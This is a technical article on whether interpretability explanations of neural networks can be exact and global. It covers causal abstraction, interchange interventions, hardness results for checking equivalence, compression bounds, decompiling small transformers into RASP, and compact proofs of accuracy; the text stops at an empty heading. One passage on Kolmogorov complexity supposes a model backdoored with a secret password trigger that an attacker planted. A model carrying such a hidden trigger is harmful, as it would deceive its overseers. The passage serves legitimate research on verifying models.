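# Can interpretability explanations of large models be exact and global?

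## What it means for an explanation to be exact and global

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the outputs are good, but nobody writes down or labels the procedure that those numbers end up encoding. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for that procedure. They propose an algorithm that a person could follow, identify the parts of the network that might carry it out, and test whether they do.

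Most explanations of large models cover a few behaviours, leave out some of the computation and match the model only roughly. An ideal explanation would be both exact and global. An exact explanation agrees with the model without error in every case it covers. A global explanation covers every input the model can receive, not just one prompt, task or list of prompts. An explanation can have either property without the other.

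In one sense, an exact and global explanation always exists. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a network's weights and formulas already account for everything it does. But a list of a billion weights doesn't show a reader the principles at work. Researchers want a far shorter explanation, and it is an open question how exact and global a shorter one can be.

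### Networks, circuits and interventions

A network is a chain of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. The weights are the fixed numbers set during training, and the activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input. Large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and have two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at each position. The model's final output is a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

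A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark. Researchers usually test this claim by intervening on the model. Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average, adding noise to it, or substituting a value from another input. If the behaviour survives the ablation of everything outside the circuit, the circuit is sufficient for that behaviour on the prompts tested and under that kind of ablation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) note in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a successful ablation does not show that the behaviour has a unique location. Geiger and colleagues add that an ablation can show whether a model uses a concept but not how.

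An interchange intervention tests more directly how a model computes its answer. The researcher runs the model on a source input and records one component's activation, then runs the model on a base input, replacing that component's activation with the recorded one. Suppose a model adds three numbers, and the researcher thinks a certain component holds the sum of the first two. Take 1 + 2 + 3 as the base and 4 + 5 + 6 as the source. If the researcher is right, the model should now answer 9 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer to either problem. If the researcher is wrong, the model is unlikely to give the predicted answer repeatedly.

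### Four choices in every claim

"This circuit explains the behaviour" is not yet something that anyone can check. It becomes checkable once its author has made four choices:

- the inputs that the claim covers, which form its declared domain if the author names them in advance;
- the readout, meaning the part of the output or of the internal state on which explanation and model must agree (the choice between two tokens, say, or all the logits, or the activations at every layer);
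- the interventions under which they must still agree, from none at all to every possible interchange;
- the error that the claim allows, which may be zero, an average distance or a share of failures.

Several groups have arrived at slightly different versions of this list. Somani (2026), whose *Towards Verifiable Transformers* uses a solver to check small circuits, counts the domain, the candidate tokens and the meaning of "ablate" as parts of the claim. Joshi and colleagues ask authors to state the quantity they are after and the class of interventions. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, treat an explanation as matching a model only relative to a data distribution, a metric and a tolerance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) go furthest in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, endorsing the view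 that people only ever interpret a network at some precision, by some measure of precision.

Full equivalence takes the strictest value of all four, so the explanation and the model must agree with zero error on every input, on the whole output and every internal quantity that the explanation mentions, and under every intervention that makes sense for both. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) consider even agreement of outputs on every input much too strong a requirement in practice. They instead require agreement with probability at least 1 − ε on inputs from a stated distribution. But they require more of the readout, because small errors in single components can compound. The explanation must match each component of the network separately and also each initial stretch of the computation.

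Work at the AI company Anthropic supplies an example of each half of the ideal. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a substitute for the MLPs of an 18-layer language model, built from units that people can more often put a name to. The network with the substitute in place is a replacement model. It runs on any prompt, so its coverage is global, but it is approximate: the largest version chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so the figure says little about easy tokens.)

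To study a single prompt, they built a local replacement model. At every layer they added back the difference between the original MLP's output and the substitute's, and they froze the attention patterns at their values on that prompt. With these changes, every activation and logit matches the original model's exactly. But *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the same kind of construction, states that the match holds only on the given input, because the corrections are specific to that input.

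This exactness is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the corrections add back whatever part of the computation the explanation leaves out, and would restore a perfect match however bad the substitute was. Ameisen and colleagues test separately for a shared mechanism, since they do not treat the match as proof of one. They perturb the units, compare how the two models respond, and report that the responses mostly agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

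### Exact causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues' theory of causal abstraction defines what it takes for a short algorithm to be an exact account of a network's insides. It treats both as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. The network L has a variable for every activation, while the algorithm H has only a few variables, such as "the sum of the first two numbers". Three translations connect them: δ turns an input to the network into an input to the algorithm, ω turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the network's activations to values of the algorithm's variables.

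Write L(b, i) for all the values in the network when it runs on input b under intervention i, and use H in the same way for the algorithm. The condition, adapted from the version that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, is then

τ(L(b, i)) = H(δ(b), ω(i))

for every input b and every intervention i that ω can translate. Put plainly, intervening on the network's parts and translating the result gives the same values as making the matching intervention on the explanation. Usually each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of activations, and the activations left over drop out of the account. The translations need limits too, since with arbitrarily complicated ones the condition becomes trivial.

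Geiger and colleagues give an example that satisfies the condition, using a network with hand-set weights. Each input is two pairs of shapes, drawn from three possible shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, one for whether each pair matches, and each corresponds to four neurons in the network's first hidden layer. There are 81 inputs, 81² combinations of base and source for swapping one variable, and 81³ for swapping both. The equation holds for all of them, and a program can confirm this by checking every case. The explanation is exact, includes internal steps, and is global over the inputs for which the task has a meaning, but it covers only a few dozen neurons in a network built for this example.

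The condition can be relaxed for networks that were not designed to satisfy it. The relaxed version uses a score for how similar the two sides of the equation are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the average. The most common special case is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. An accuracy of 100% on a sample of these interventions is still weaker than the equation, both because it covers only a sample and because, as Palumbo and colleagues object, the measure compares final outputs and never directly compares the internal values.

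Pîslar and colleagues found a gap between the two standards when they trained GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. The model did the task perfectly, so "it adds the numbers" described its output exactly. To find out in what order it added, they tested rival algorithms layer by layer with interchange interventions. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and only the total was left by layer 11. Between those layers, every algorithm with a partial sum correctly predicted the results of some interventions but not all, and "first plus second, then third" did better than the other two orders.

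One algorithm, which adds all three numbers in a single step, did score perfectly at every layer, but the authors rightly call it trivial. As a remedy, they assigned different simple algorithms to different inputs and left some inputs without any internal explanation. The explanation became more accurate as they tried to explain fewer inputs. A perfect score therefore means little unless we also know how much of the model's computation the explanation describes, and for how many inputs.

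### The parity of three bits

Parity is a small example that illustrates all of this. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. Computing it is a standard test problem in the theory of computation, and Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a transformer needs at least two layers to do so. Suppose a network computes the parity of three bits correctly, and the proposed explanation is "it copies the last bit".

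| Input | Network (parity) | "Copy the last bit" | Agree? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The explanation is right on 4 of the 8 inputs, the accuracy expected from random guessing. Any explanation that ignores a bit is also right on exactly half the inputs, because flipping that bit changes the parity but not the explanation's answer.

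Suppose an explanation of three-bit parity must pass a finite audit, a fixed list of tests, and the list is 000, 001, 110 and 111. "Copy the last bit" passes every test. This explanation is true on the declared domain "inputs whose first two bits are equal" but false as a global claim, and the audit results don't reveal the error. A longer list doesn't help by itself. With 30 bits, the same explanation agrees with parity on 2²⁹ inputs, over 500 million, and would pass any audit confined to them.

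Interventions may not reveal the mechanism either. Suppose the network computes the parity of three bits in two steps. A hidden unit p is 1 if the first two bits differ, and the output is 1 if p differs from the third bit. On all four audited inputs p is 0, so the output stays the same whether p is set to zero, to its average over the audit, or to its value on another audited input. A researcher who relied only on these tests would conclude that p plays no part in the computation, even though it is half of the mechanism.

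One way to compute parity is to keep a running parity. Another is to count the 1s, and *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) contains a circuit that does this. For three bits, the circuit has three hidden gates. G₁ is 1 if the input contains at least one 1, G₂ is 1 if it contains at least two, and G₃ is 1 if it contains three. The output is 1 if G₁ − G₂ + G₃ is at least 1. For the input 101, the gates are 1, 1 and 0, so the sum is 0 and the output is 0.

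Both mechanisms give the right answer on all eight inputs, so running parity is an exact and global explanation of the counting network's outputs. This match in outputs is called behavioural faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness also requires the internal steps to match, which is why Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that equal outputs are not enough if the algorithms behind them differ.

An interchange intervention distinguishes the two. Suppose the base input is 000 and the sources are 110 and then 101. If running parity were the mechanism, some part of the network would hold p, which is 0 for 110 and 1 for 101, so copying that part's value from each source run into the base run should give the output 0 for 110 and 1 for 101. But every gate in the counting network depends only on the number of 1s in the input, so the network never computes whether the first two bits differ. Since both sources contain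 two 1s, the two swaps give the same output whichever gates the researcher copies, and at least one of them must contradict the explanation.

Sun and Toneva (2026) built a larger version of this situation in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six procedures for it as transformers, four that sort the list and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate. They then compared the models' internal activations, using a score that is near 1 when models are indistinguishable by this comparison and near 0 when they are cleanly separated. The score averaged 0.43 between different sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

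## Checking whether a full equivalence proof is possible

The direct way to prove that an explanation is equivalent to a model is to run both on every input and compare their outputs. That worked for the network that compared pairs of shapes, which has 81 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible prompts of exactly ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion prompts per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years to check them all. For 1,000-token prompts, the number of possibilities has roughly 4,700 digits.

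But a proof that uses the structure of the weights can cover all the inputs at once, without checking them one by one. For example, if we swap two neurons in a hidden layer of any network, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the new network adds up the same terms in a different order. In exact arithmetic it therefore gives the same output on every input, and we can know this without running either network. (On a real computer the outputs may differ in the last digit, because rounding depends on the order of addition.) Compact proofs about small models also depend on using the structure of the weights.

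It is much less clear whether anyone can find such a proof for a trained network and an explanation short enough to read. Complexity theory has results on how long the check could take, and information theory has results on whether a short exact explanation exists.

### The hardness of the general problem

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Almost certainly, no procedure can take any two networks of such units, with bits as inputs, and quickly decide whether they agree on every input. Such a procedure would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Nobody knows an algorithm for SAT that is fast on every formula, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A fast one would also give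 fast solutions to every other problem in the class NP, which contains the problems whose solutions are quick to check. Problems at least as hard as SAT are called NP-hard, and those that are also in NP are NP-complete.

The proof turns a formula into a network. Take "(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y)", which has three clauses. Each clause gets a hidden unit that outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true:

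- r₁ = ReLU(1 − x − y)
- r₂ = ReLU(x − y)
- r₃ = ReLU(y)

The network's output is ReLU(1 − r₁ − r₂ − r₃), which is 1 if every clause is true and 0 otherwise. The third clause requires y to be 0, and the first two then require x to be both 0 and 1. So the output is 0 on all four inputs, and the network is equivalent to one that always outputs 0. If we delete the third clause, the equivalence fails, because setting y to 1 gives the output 1.

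The same construction works for a formula of any size in this form, and the network is about as large as the formula. The network equals the constant 0 exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast equivalence checker would be a fast SAT solver. The argument also holds for all inputs between 0 and 1, not just bits, if the output unit also subtracts each input's distance from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer.

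Proving that two networks differ can be much easier than proving they are equivalent, because one input on which they disagree is enough, and anyone can confirm it by running both. A reviewer can therefore refute a wrong explanation with a single example, while the author of a correct one may have no short way to prove it.

Circuit discovery adds a second search, this one over possible circuits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and so about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, and a researcher who wants a globally faithful circuit has to compare each candidate with the model on every input. Even one comparison can be hard. In the network built from a formula, one possible "circuit" leaves out all the clause units and fixes their values at 1. This circuit always outputs 0, so it matches the full network on every input only if the formula has no solution.

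*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyzes many versions of this search for MLPs. Many are intractable, including versions that only require an approximate answer, but the paper gives fast algorithms for some less demanding ones.

Explaining a single prediction can be computationally hard too. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) proposes judging how interpretable a type of model is by how much computation its explanations take. One problem it studies is finding the smallest set of input features whose change could flip the model's answer, which is NP-complete for neural networks.

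Restricting the proof to a narrower domain, such as "realistic inputs", does not always help either. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) studies the case where a second model determines which inputs count as realistic. Suppose a decision tree classifies an image, and we want a set of pixels that guarantees the answer whatever the other pixels are, where removing any pixel from the set would break the guarantee. An algorithm can find such a set quickly if the guarantee covers all images, but the problem can become NP-hard if the guarantee covers only the images that the second model accepts.

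Checking equivalence can be hard even for constant functions if a neural network decides what belongs to the domain. A function that always outputs 0 and a function that always outputs 1 agree throughout a domain only if the domain is empty. Checking whether it is empty means checking whether the network accepts any input, which is again a satisfiability problem. A domain with a simple description, such as "strings of ten digits", avoids this difficulty.

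*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that verifying transformers is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm, however long it runs, gives the right answer in every case. A standard way to prove such a result is to build a model that reads its input string as a complete record of a given computer program's run and accepts it only if every step follows from the one before. The model then accepts some string exactly when the program eventually halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs.

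This argument applies only if inputs can be arbitrarily long. A model with a finite vocabulary and a fixed maximum prompt length has finitely many inputs, so in principle any question about its outputs can be answered by checking every input. In practice there are too many to check, because the number of possible inputs has thousands of digits.

### Easy cases of hard problems

All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that works quickly, or at all, on every network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to check. For example, it is easy to check two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons. SAT is a good precedent, since engineers routinely solve very large formulas that come from checking chips and software.

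Jiang and colleagues give an example closer to transformers. They worked with C-RASP, a small language that researchers have used to describe what transformers can compute. Its programs count the positions in a string that meet some condition and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program for balanced brackets counts the opening and closing brackets read so far and records a violation whenever there are more closing brackets than opening ones. It accepts the string if there was no violation and the two totals are equal at the end.

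No algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program even whether the language it accepts is trivial, so any tool for checking equivalence must fail on some programs. Jiang and colleagues nonetheless translated C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software, and ran an existing model checker on them, a tool for proving that a property holds at every step of every possible run. This method can prove that two programs accept the same strings, whatever their length. It succeeded on benchmarks from the literature, where finding a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds in total.

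The programs were short and had precisely defined operations, though, while a trained transformer is a large set of decimal numbers. To use the checker on a transformer, someone would first have to find a short equivalent program, and there may not be one.

### Simpler explanations and the Kolmogorov argument

The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f on every input. The choice of programming language changes K(f) by at most a constant. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity to measure how simple an explanation is, and proves that any explanation g much simpler than the model f differs from f on at least one input.

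To prove the theorem, suppose that g is simpler than f but agrees with it on every input. Then the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) can't be larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest exact description of f.

The theorem is a practical restriction only if K(f) is large. A counting argument shows that it is very large for most functions. Fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs are at most 1,000 bits long, while there are 2 to the power 2³⁰ ways to assign a yes or no to every string of 30 bits, so almost none of these functions can be computed by a program that short. But some can, such as parity, which fits on a single line of code. Training also doesn't pick functions at random, so the counting argument doesn't show that K(f) is large for a trained model.

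The number of weights gives only an upper limit on K(f), which may be far lower. For example, suppose a transformer with three million weights is trained on strings that a program generates. Perhaps a thousand lines of self-contained code could generate the data, train the network from a fixed random seed and then run it. That code computes exactly the same function as the network and is hundreds of times shorter than the list of weights, but a reader would learn almost nothing from it about how the network gets its answers. So a low K(f) does not guarantee a readable explanation. And since no algorithm can compute K(f) in general, a researcher usually can't tell how short an exact explanation the theorem allows.

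The theorem also gives no estimate of how often a simpler explanation is wrong. Suppose a model outputs 1 on a single randomly chosen 1,000-bit password and 0 on every other 1,000-bit string. Any exact program has to contain the password in some form, so K(f) is about 1,000 bits. "It always outputs 0" is much shorter and is wrong on only one input out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. That explanation is excellent for most purposes, but it leaves out the most important fact about the model if the password unlocks harmful behaviour that an attacker planted.

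Rao concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. The theorem alone does not support this conclusion, because an explanation that is wrong on only one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ inputs has negligible error by most standards.

### Four conditions that conflict

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a result that also takes the model's performance into account. They argue that four things can't all be true: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful. Complete faithfulness here means that a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation, to any precision, for every input. They use only the fact that an interpretable explanation has to be short, and don't try to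 define interpretability further.

A model's own weights and code are a completely faithful explanation of it, but far too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person reading day and night at normal speed would cover about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion weights, small by 2026 standards, takes up 16 billion bits.

Their theorem is an inequality. Let x be an input, y a correct output, and Q(y|x) the probability that the model gives y. The model's loss on this pair is −log₂ Q(y|x), which is small if the model considered the right output likely. Let ℓ be the length in bits of an exact explanation of the model's behaviour on x, and let C(y|x) be the length of the shortest program that turns x into y. Then

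loss + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model, the input or the output. The proof treats the explanation as part of a compression scheme:

1. From the explanation, a program can compute the probability of every possible output.
2. The program divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one stretch per output, each as long as that output's probability. A number inside the stretch for y identifies y, and a number with about −log₂ Q(y|x) binary digits is precise enough.
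3. The explanation, this number and a fixed decoder therefore form a program that turns x into y. The extra logarithm pays for marking where the explanation ends.
4. No program that turns x into y is shorter than C(y|x), so the combined length must be at least that.

Averaging over inputs and outputs shows that the explanation has to be long if correct answers are complex on average and the model's loss is low. This also applies to global explanations, because a global explanation must be at least about as long as an explanation for any one input.

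How much the inequality excludes depends on the gap between C(y|x) and the loss. Random variation in the answers raises both, so it does not create a gap. Suzuki and Wang note that if complexity is measured by entropy, the usual measure of unpredictability, the inequality implies nothing about the length of the explanation. In their example of a large gap, the environment has a single correct answer, a long string that no short program can produce. A model that always gives this answer has no loss, but an exact explanation of it must contain the string or something equally long. Memorised facts are the natural counterpart in a language model.

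The inequality also never requires an explanation much longer than the model's answer. A program can always print the answer directly, so C(y|x) is never much more than the answer's length. If the readout is one token from a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is about 16 bits, or two characters of text. For a reply of 2,000 characters, the limit is about 2,000 characters, which anyone could read in a few minutes. Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the internal activations as part of the output, and this would raise the limit. But for the text that a chatbot produces, the inequality can't show that an exact explanation would be too long to read.

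They recommend that AI governance assume that explanations will always be incomplete. That may be good advice for large language models, but the theorem supports it only if no short program performs as well as these models do. They state this hypothesis openly and say that no calculation can confirm it. Their best evidence is that programs wrote text badly until very large models came along.

### Decompiling small transformers into RASP

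So none of these theorems settles whether a given network has an explanation that is both exact and readable. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) looked for such explanations directly in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a simple programming language for describing the computations transformers perform, and C-RASP is one of its dialects. They defined another dialect with an operation for each part of a transformer. "Select" scores how much each position attends to each earlier one, "aggregate" averages a variable using those scores, an element-wise operation represents an MLP, and "project" turns variables into logits.

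They first prove that a transformer built like GPT-2 has an exact translation into this language, assuming that a fixed factor can replace the rescaling in layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position by how spread out they are, so the factor generally varies with the input.

The proof is by induction on the layers. Before the first layer, a position's activations are the sum of a token term and a position term, which correspond to the program's first two variables. Suppose that at some layer the activations are a sum of terms, each a fixed matrix times a program variable. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into one term for each pair of variables, and each term becomes a "select". The head's output is a weighted average of these sums, which equals the sum of the weighted averages of their terms, so each variable needs one "aggregate".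 With the MLP's operation added, the next layer's activations are again a sum of the same kind. After the last layer, the logits are a sum of "project" terms.

Each head makes a new copy of every existing variable. In a model with four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, and the number of "select" lines grows about a hundredfold. By Huang and colleagues' formula, such models with one, two, three and four layers need 56, 2,016, 165,616 and 16,201,616 lines respectively. A network with the 12 layers and 12 heads of GPT-2 small would need more than 10³² lines. These programs are exact and global under the assumption about layer normalisation, but the longer ones are as unreadable as the weights.

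The second stage shortens the program. An optimiser replaces inputs to each operation with zeros or constants, balancing the program's length against the change in the model's output. It works on groups of lines at first, so it never has to write out the full program. Where possible, the method then replaces learned matrices and MLPs with standard pieces from a library, such as "attend to the previous token".

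For finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer and a four-layer model both reduced to the same kind of three-line program, which averages the tokens to get the frequency of each, uses the frequencies as the logits, and chooses the highest. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program had four lines. It compares the shares of opening and closing brackets so far, and allows a closing bracket if there are more opening ones, or the end of the string if the shares are equal.

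Huang and colleagues trained models with one, two or four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). The training strings had at most 50 tokens, and the tests went up to 150. They expected a short program only where a model still worked on the longer strings, since earlier research had linked this ability to short RASP programs. That is mostly what they found:

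| | Total | Best model works on longer strings | Of these, yielded a program | Of the rest, yielded a program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 11 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 17 | 14 | 9 | 0 |

Parity was among the failures. The best model for it was right on 94% of strings of the training lengths but only 63% of the longest ones. This fits the theory, since C-RASP can't express parity.

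The five failures among models that did work on longer strings are harder to dismiss, because all five models were 100% accurate at every length tested. One of them handled brackets nested at most three deep, although the models for depths of two, four and twelve all yielded programs. All five rely on the varying part of layer normalisation, so a fixed factor can't replace it. The method can therefore fail even on a perfectly accurate model of a simple rule.

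Whether a model yields a program also depends on the random seed used in training. For each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks, Huang and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their seed, and 56 of the 80 yielded a program. All ten models yielded one for finding the most frequent character, for the binary version of that task and for sorting, but only one did for counting from one number to another. The ten models for the most frequent character had seven different pruned structures but all yielded the same program, so models with different circuits can share a program.

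Six models were nearly perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens but failed on the longest ones. When the program had to match the model only up to 50 tokens, the method found one for three of them. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation with its fixed version still destroyed almost all agreement, so the method found no simple program even on these shorter strings.

The final programs are not exact. Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program matches the model's answer on at least 90% of randomly sampled strings of up to 150 tokens, and nobody has checked the strings outside the sample. For the algorithmic tasks, they compare only the top token at each position that counted in training, so the other logits may differ. The guarantee from the first stage doesn't carry over, because it depends on an assumption that trained models meet only approximately, and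 because pruning changes the function.

Model checking might close part of this gap. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted form of their language, with rounded values and no position variable, defines exactly the same functions as C-RASP. So in principle, a model checker like the one Jiang and colleagues used could prove that some decompiled programs follow a stated rule on strings of every length. The evidence that a program matches the network would still come from sampled tests.

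Huang and colleagues think that no simple RASP program is likely to capture all of a full-sized language model, because the training text is so varied. They find it more plausible that such models contain small programs for particular subtasks. Other researchers have started to replace single attention heads with code.

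## Proving a claim over every input of a small model

Even when full equivalence can't be proved, a proof covering every input can still establish the weaker claim that the model answers at least a stated share of them correctly. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved claims of this kind about small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They first worked out how the models got their answers, then used that knowledge to write compact proofs, which take far less computation than running the model on every input.

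Each proof establishes that

average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

for some number b. If b is 0.95, the model's top answer is right on at least 95% of inputs. The claim leaves room for errors on the rest, and it covers neither the other logits nor the internal steps. But unlike a test score, it doesn't depend on a sample.

A proof has two parts:

- a mathematical argument that a certain computation on a model's weights never gives a number above the model's true accuracy, whatever the weights are;
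- a record of running that computation on one particular model, which gives b.

The record of the computation is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. At one extreme, the computation always returns 0, which is a valid but uninformative lower bound on any model's accuracy. At the other, it runs the model on every input and returns the exact accuracy.

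Every proof in between depends on how it treats the remainder, the part of the model that the explanation leaves out. An ordinary ablation can't support a proof, because the remainder's real value might reduce accuracy more than its replacement does. Gross and colleagues instead give the remainder the value that reduces accuracy most. If the model's answer is still right, it must also be right with the real value.

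(Strictly, the argument is about exact arithmetic, while computers round. Gross and colleagues leave that gap open, though they expect existing methods to close it.)

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues' main test case is Max-of-4, in which a model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all and compare each bound with the true value. The model is a transformer with one layer, one attention head, no MLP and no layer normalisation, and it has about 8,300 weights. They trained 151 of these models from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

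All the models work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 10, 12, 11, 3, this puts about 73% of the attention on 12, 21% on 11 and 6% on 10. Each number mainly raises its own logit, so 12 gets the highest logit. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only one input in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small.

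The order of the numbers could also affect the answer, as could a direct path that carries the last number past the attention head to the output. Both have little effect. When Gross and colleagues removed the influence of order on attention, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. That would be enough evidence for many interpretability studies, but a proof has to establish a limit on each effect that holds for every input.

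### From four numbers to three

The longest of their compact proofs uses the fact that the model's output depends on a weighted average. Take one wrong answer, and let d be the direct path's contribution to its lead over the right answer. Let sᵢ be the attention score of the i-th number, and let vᵢ be the lead that the wrong answer would get from attending only to that number. The model prefers the right answer if

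d + (Σ exp(sᵢ) vᵢ) / (Σ exp(sᵢ)) < 0.

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, which is positive, gives

Σ exp(sᵢ)(vᵢ + d) < 0.

Now each number contributes a separate term. If we ignore order, the sum of the terms for the input 50, 7, 30, 20 is the average of the sums for 50, 7, 7, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20. If both of those sums are negative, it is too. The same holds for every other wrong answer, so a model that is right on the two simpler inputs must also be right on the original one.

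The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a set of seminar slides by Gross, gives the number of inputs to check as 1,048,576, a sixteenth of the total. The computation also reuses tables of attention scores and logit effects instead of running the model again for each input. Together these two steps cut the work from about 2⁴⁷ operations to 2²⁵, a factor of four million. This is called the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

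The real proof also has to allow for order, and it saves time by taking the worst case for some parts of the model separately. For example, the direct path may favour one wrong answer while the attention head favours another. The resulting bound averages 95.3%. The proof doesn't cover the other 4.7%, about 790,000 inputs, although the model is right on nearly all of them.

The bound comes from counting specific inputs on which the model must be right. On those inputs, "it outputs the largest number" describes the model's top answer exactly, apart from rounding. So the proof also gives an exact claim on a smaller domain, although the computation determines which inputs that domain contains.

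The method is most useful on longer inputs. A list of 20 numbers has 64²⁰ possible values, about 10³⁶, and running them all would take roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. Gross and colleagues trained new sets of 151 models on longer lists and ran the cubic proof on each set in under two minutes. The average bounds were 94.1% for five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

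### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

A proof that uses less than cubic compute cannot check every combination of three numbers. The next proof relies on how quickly attention falls off for numbers below the largest. In the model that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, a number that got all the attention could typically raise a wrong logit by about 43 relative to the others. A number one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, which reduces this effect to about 13. The effect is about 1.1 for a number three below the largest and about 0.3 for a number four below. Copying the largest number typically gives the right answer a lead of at least 7, so numbers well below the largest hardly matter.

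The sub-cubic proof therefore sets a gap for each combination of largest and last number, usually between 1 and 5. It groups all the numbers below the gap and assumes a worst case that combines the most attention any member gets with the most harmful effect any member has on the logits, even if these belong to different numbers. It counts an input as wrong if any other number falls inside the gap, which excludes about 6.9% of inputs in that model from those it can prove correct. Finding good gaps can take longer than running every input, but the length of the proof includes only the computation needed to check them.

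Taking the worst case for two parts of a model separately can give a much looser bound than taking it for both together. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but minimising each part separately uses y = 0 for the first and y = 10 for the second, which gives a bound of −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking any worst case. Without this step, the average bound for their sub-cubic proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%.

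They built 102 proof strategies in all, 100 of them variants of the sub-cubic one. These are some of the average results over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cheaper bound on attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
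| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last bound guarantees about 57 correct answers out of 16.8 million, although the direct path contributes almost nothing to the model's real answers. The table also shows that the bounds that are supposed to take less computation save no measurable amount at this size. The computation they need grows more slowly as models get larger, so any saving would come in larger models than any tested here.

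### How small errors compound

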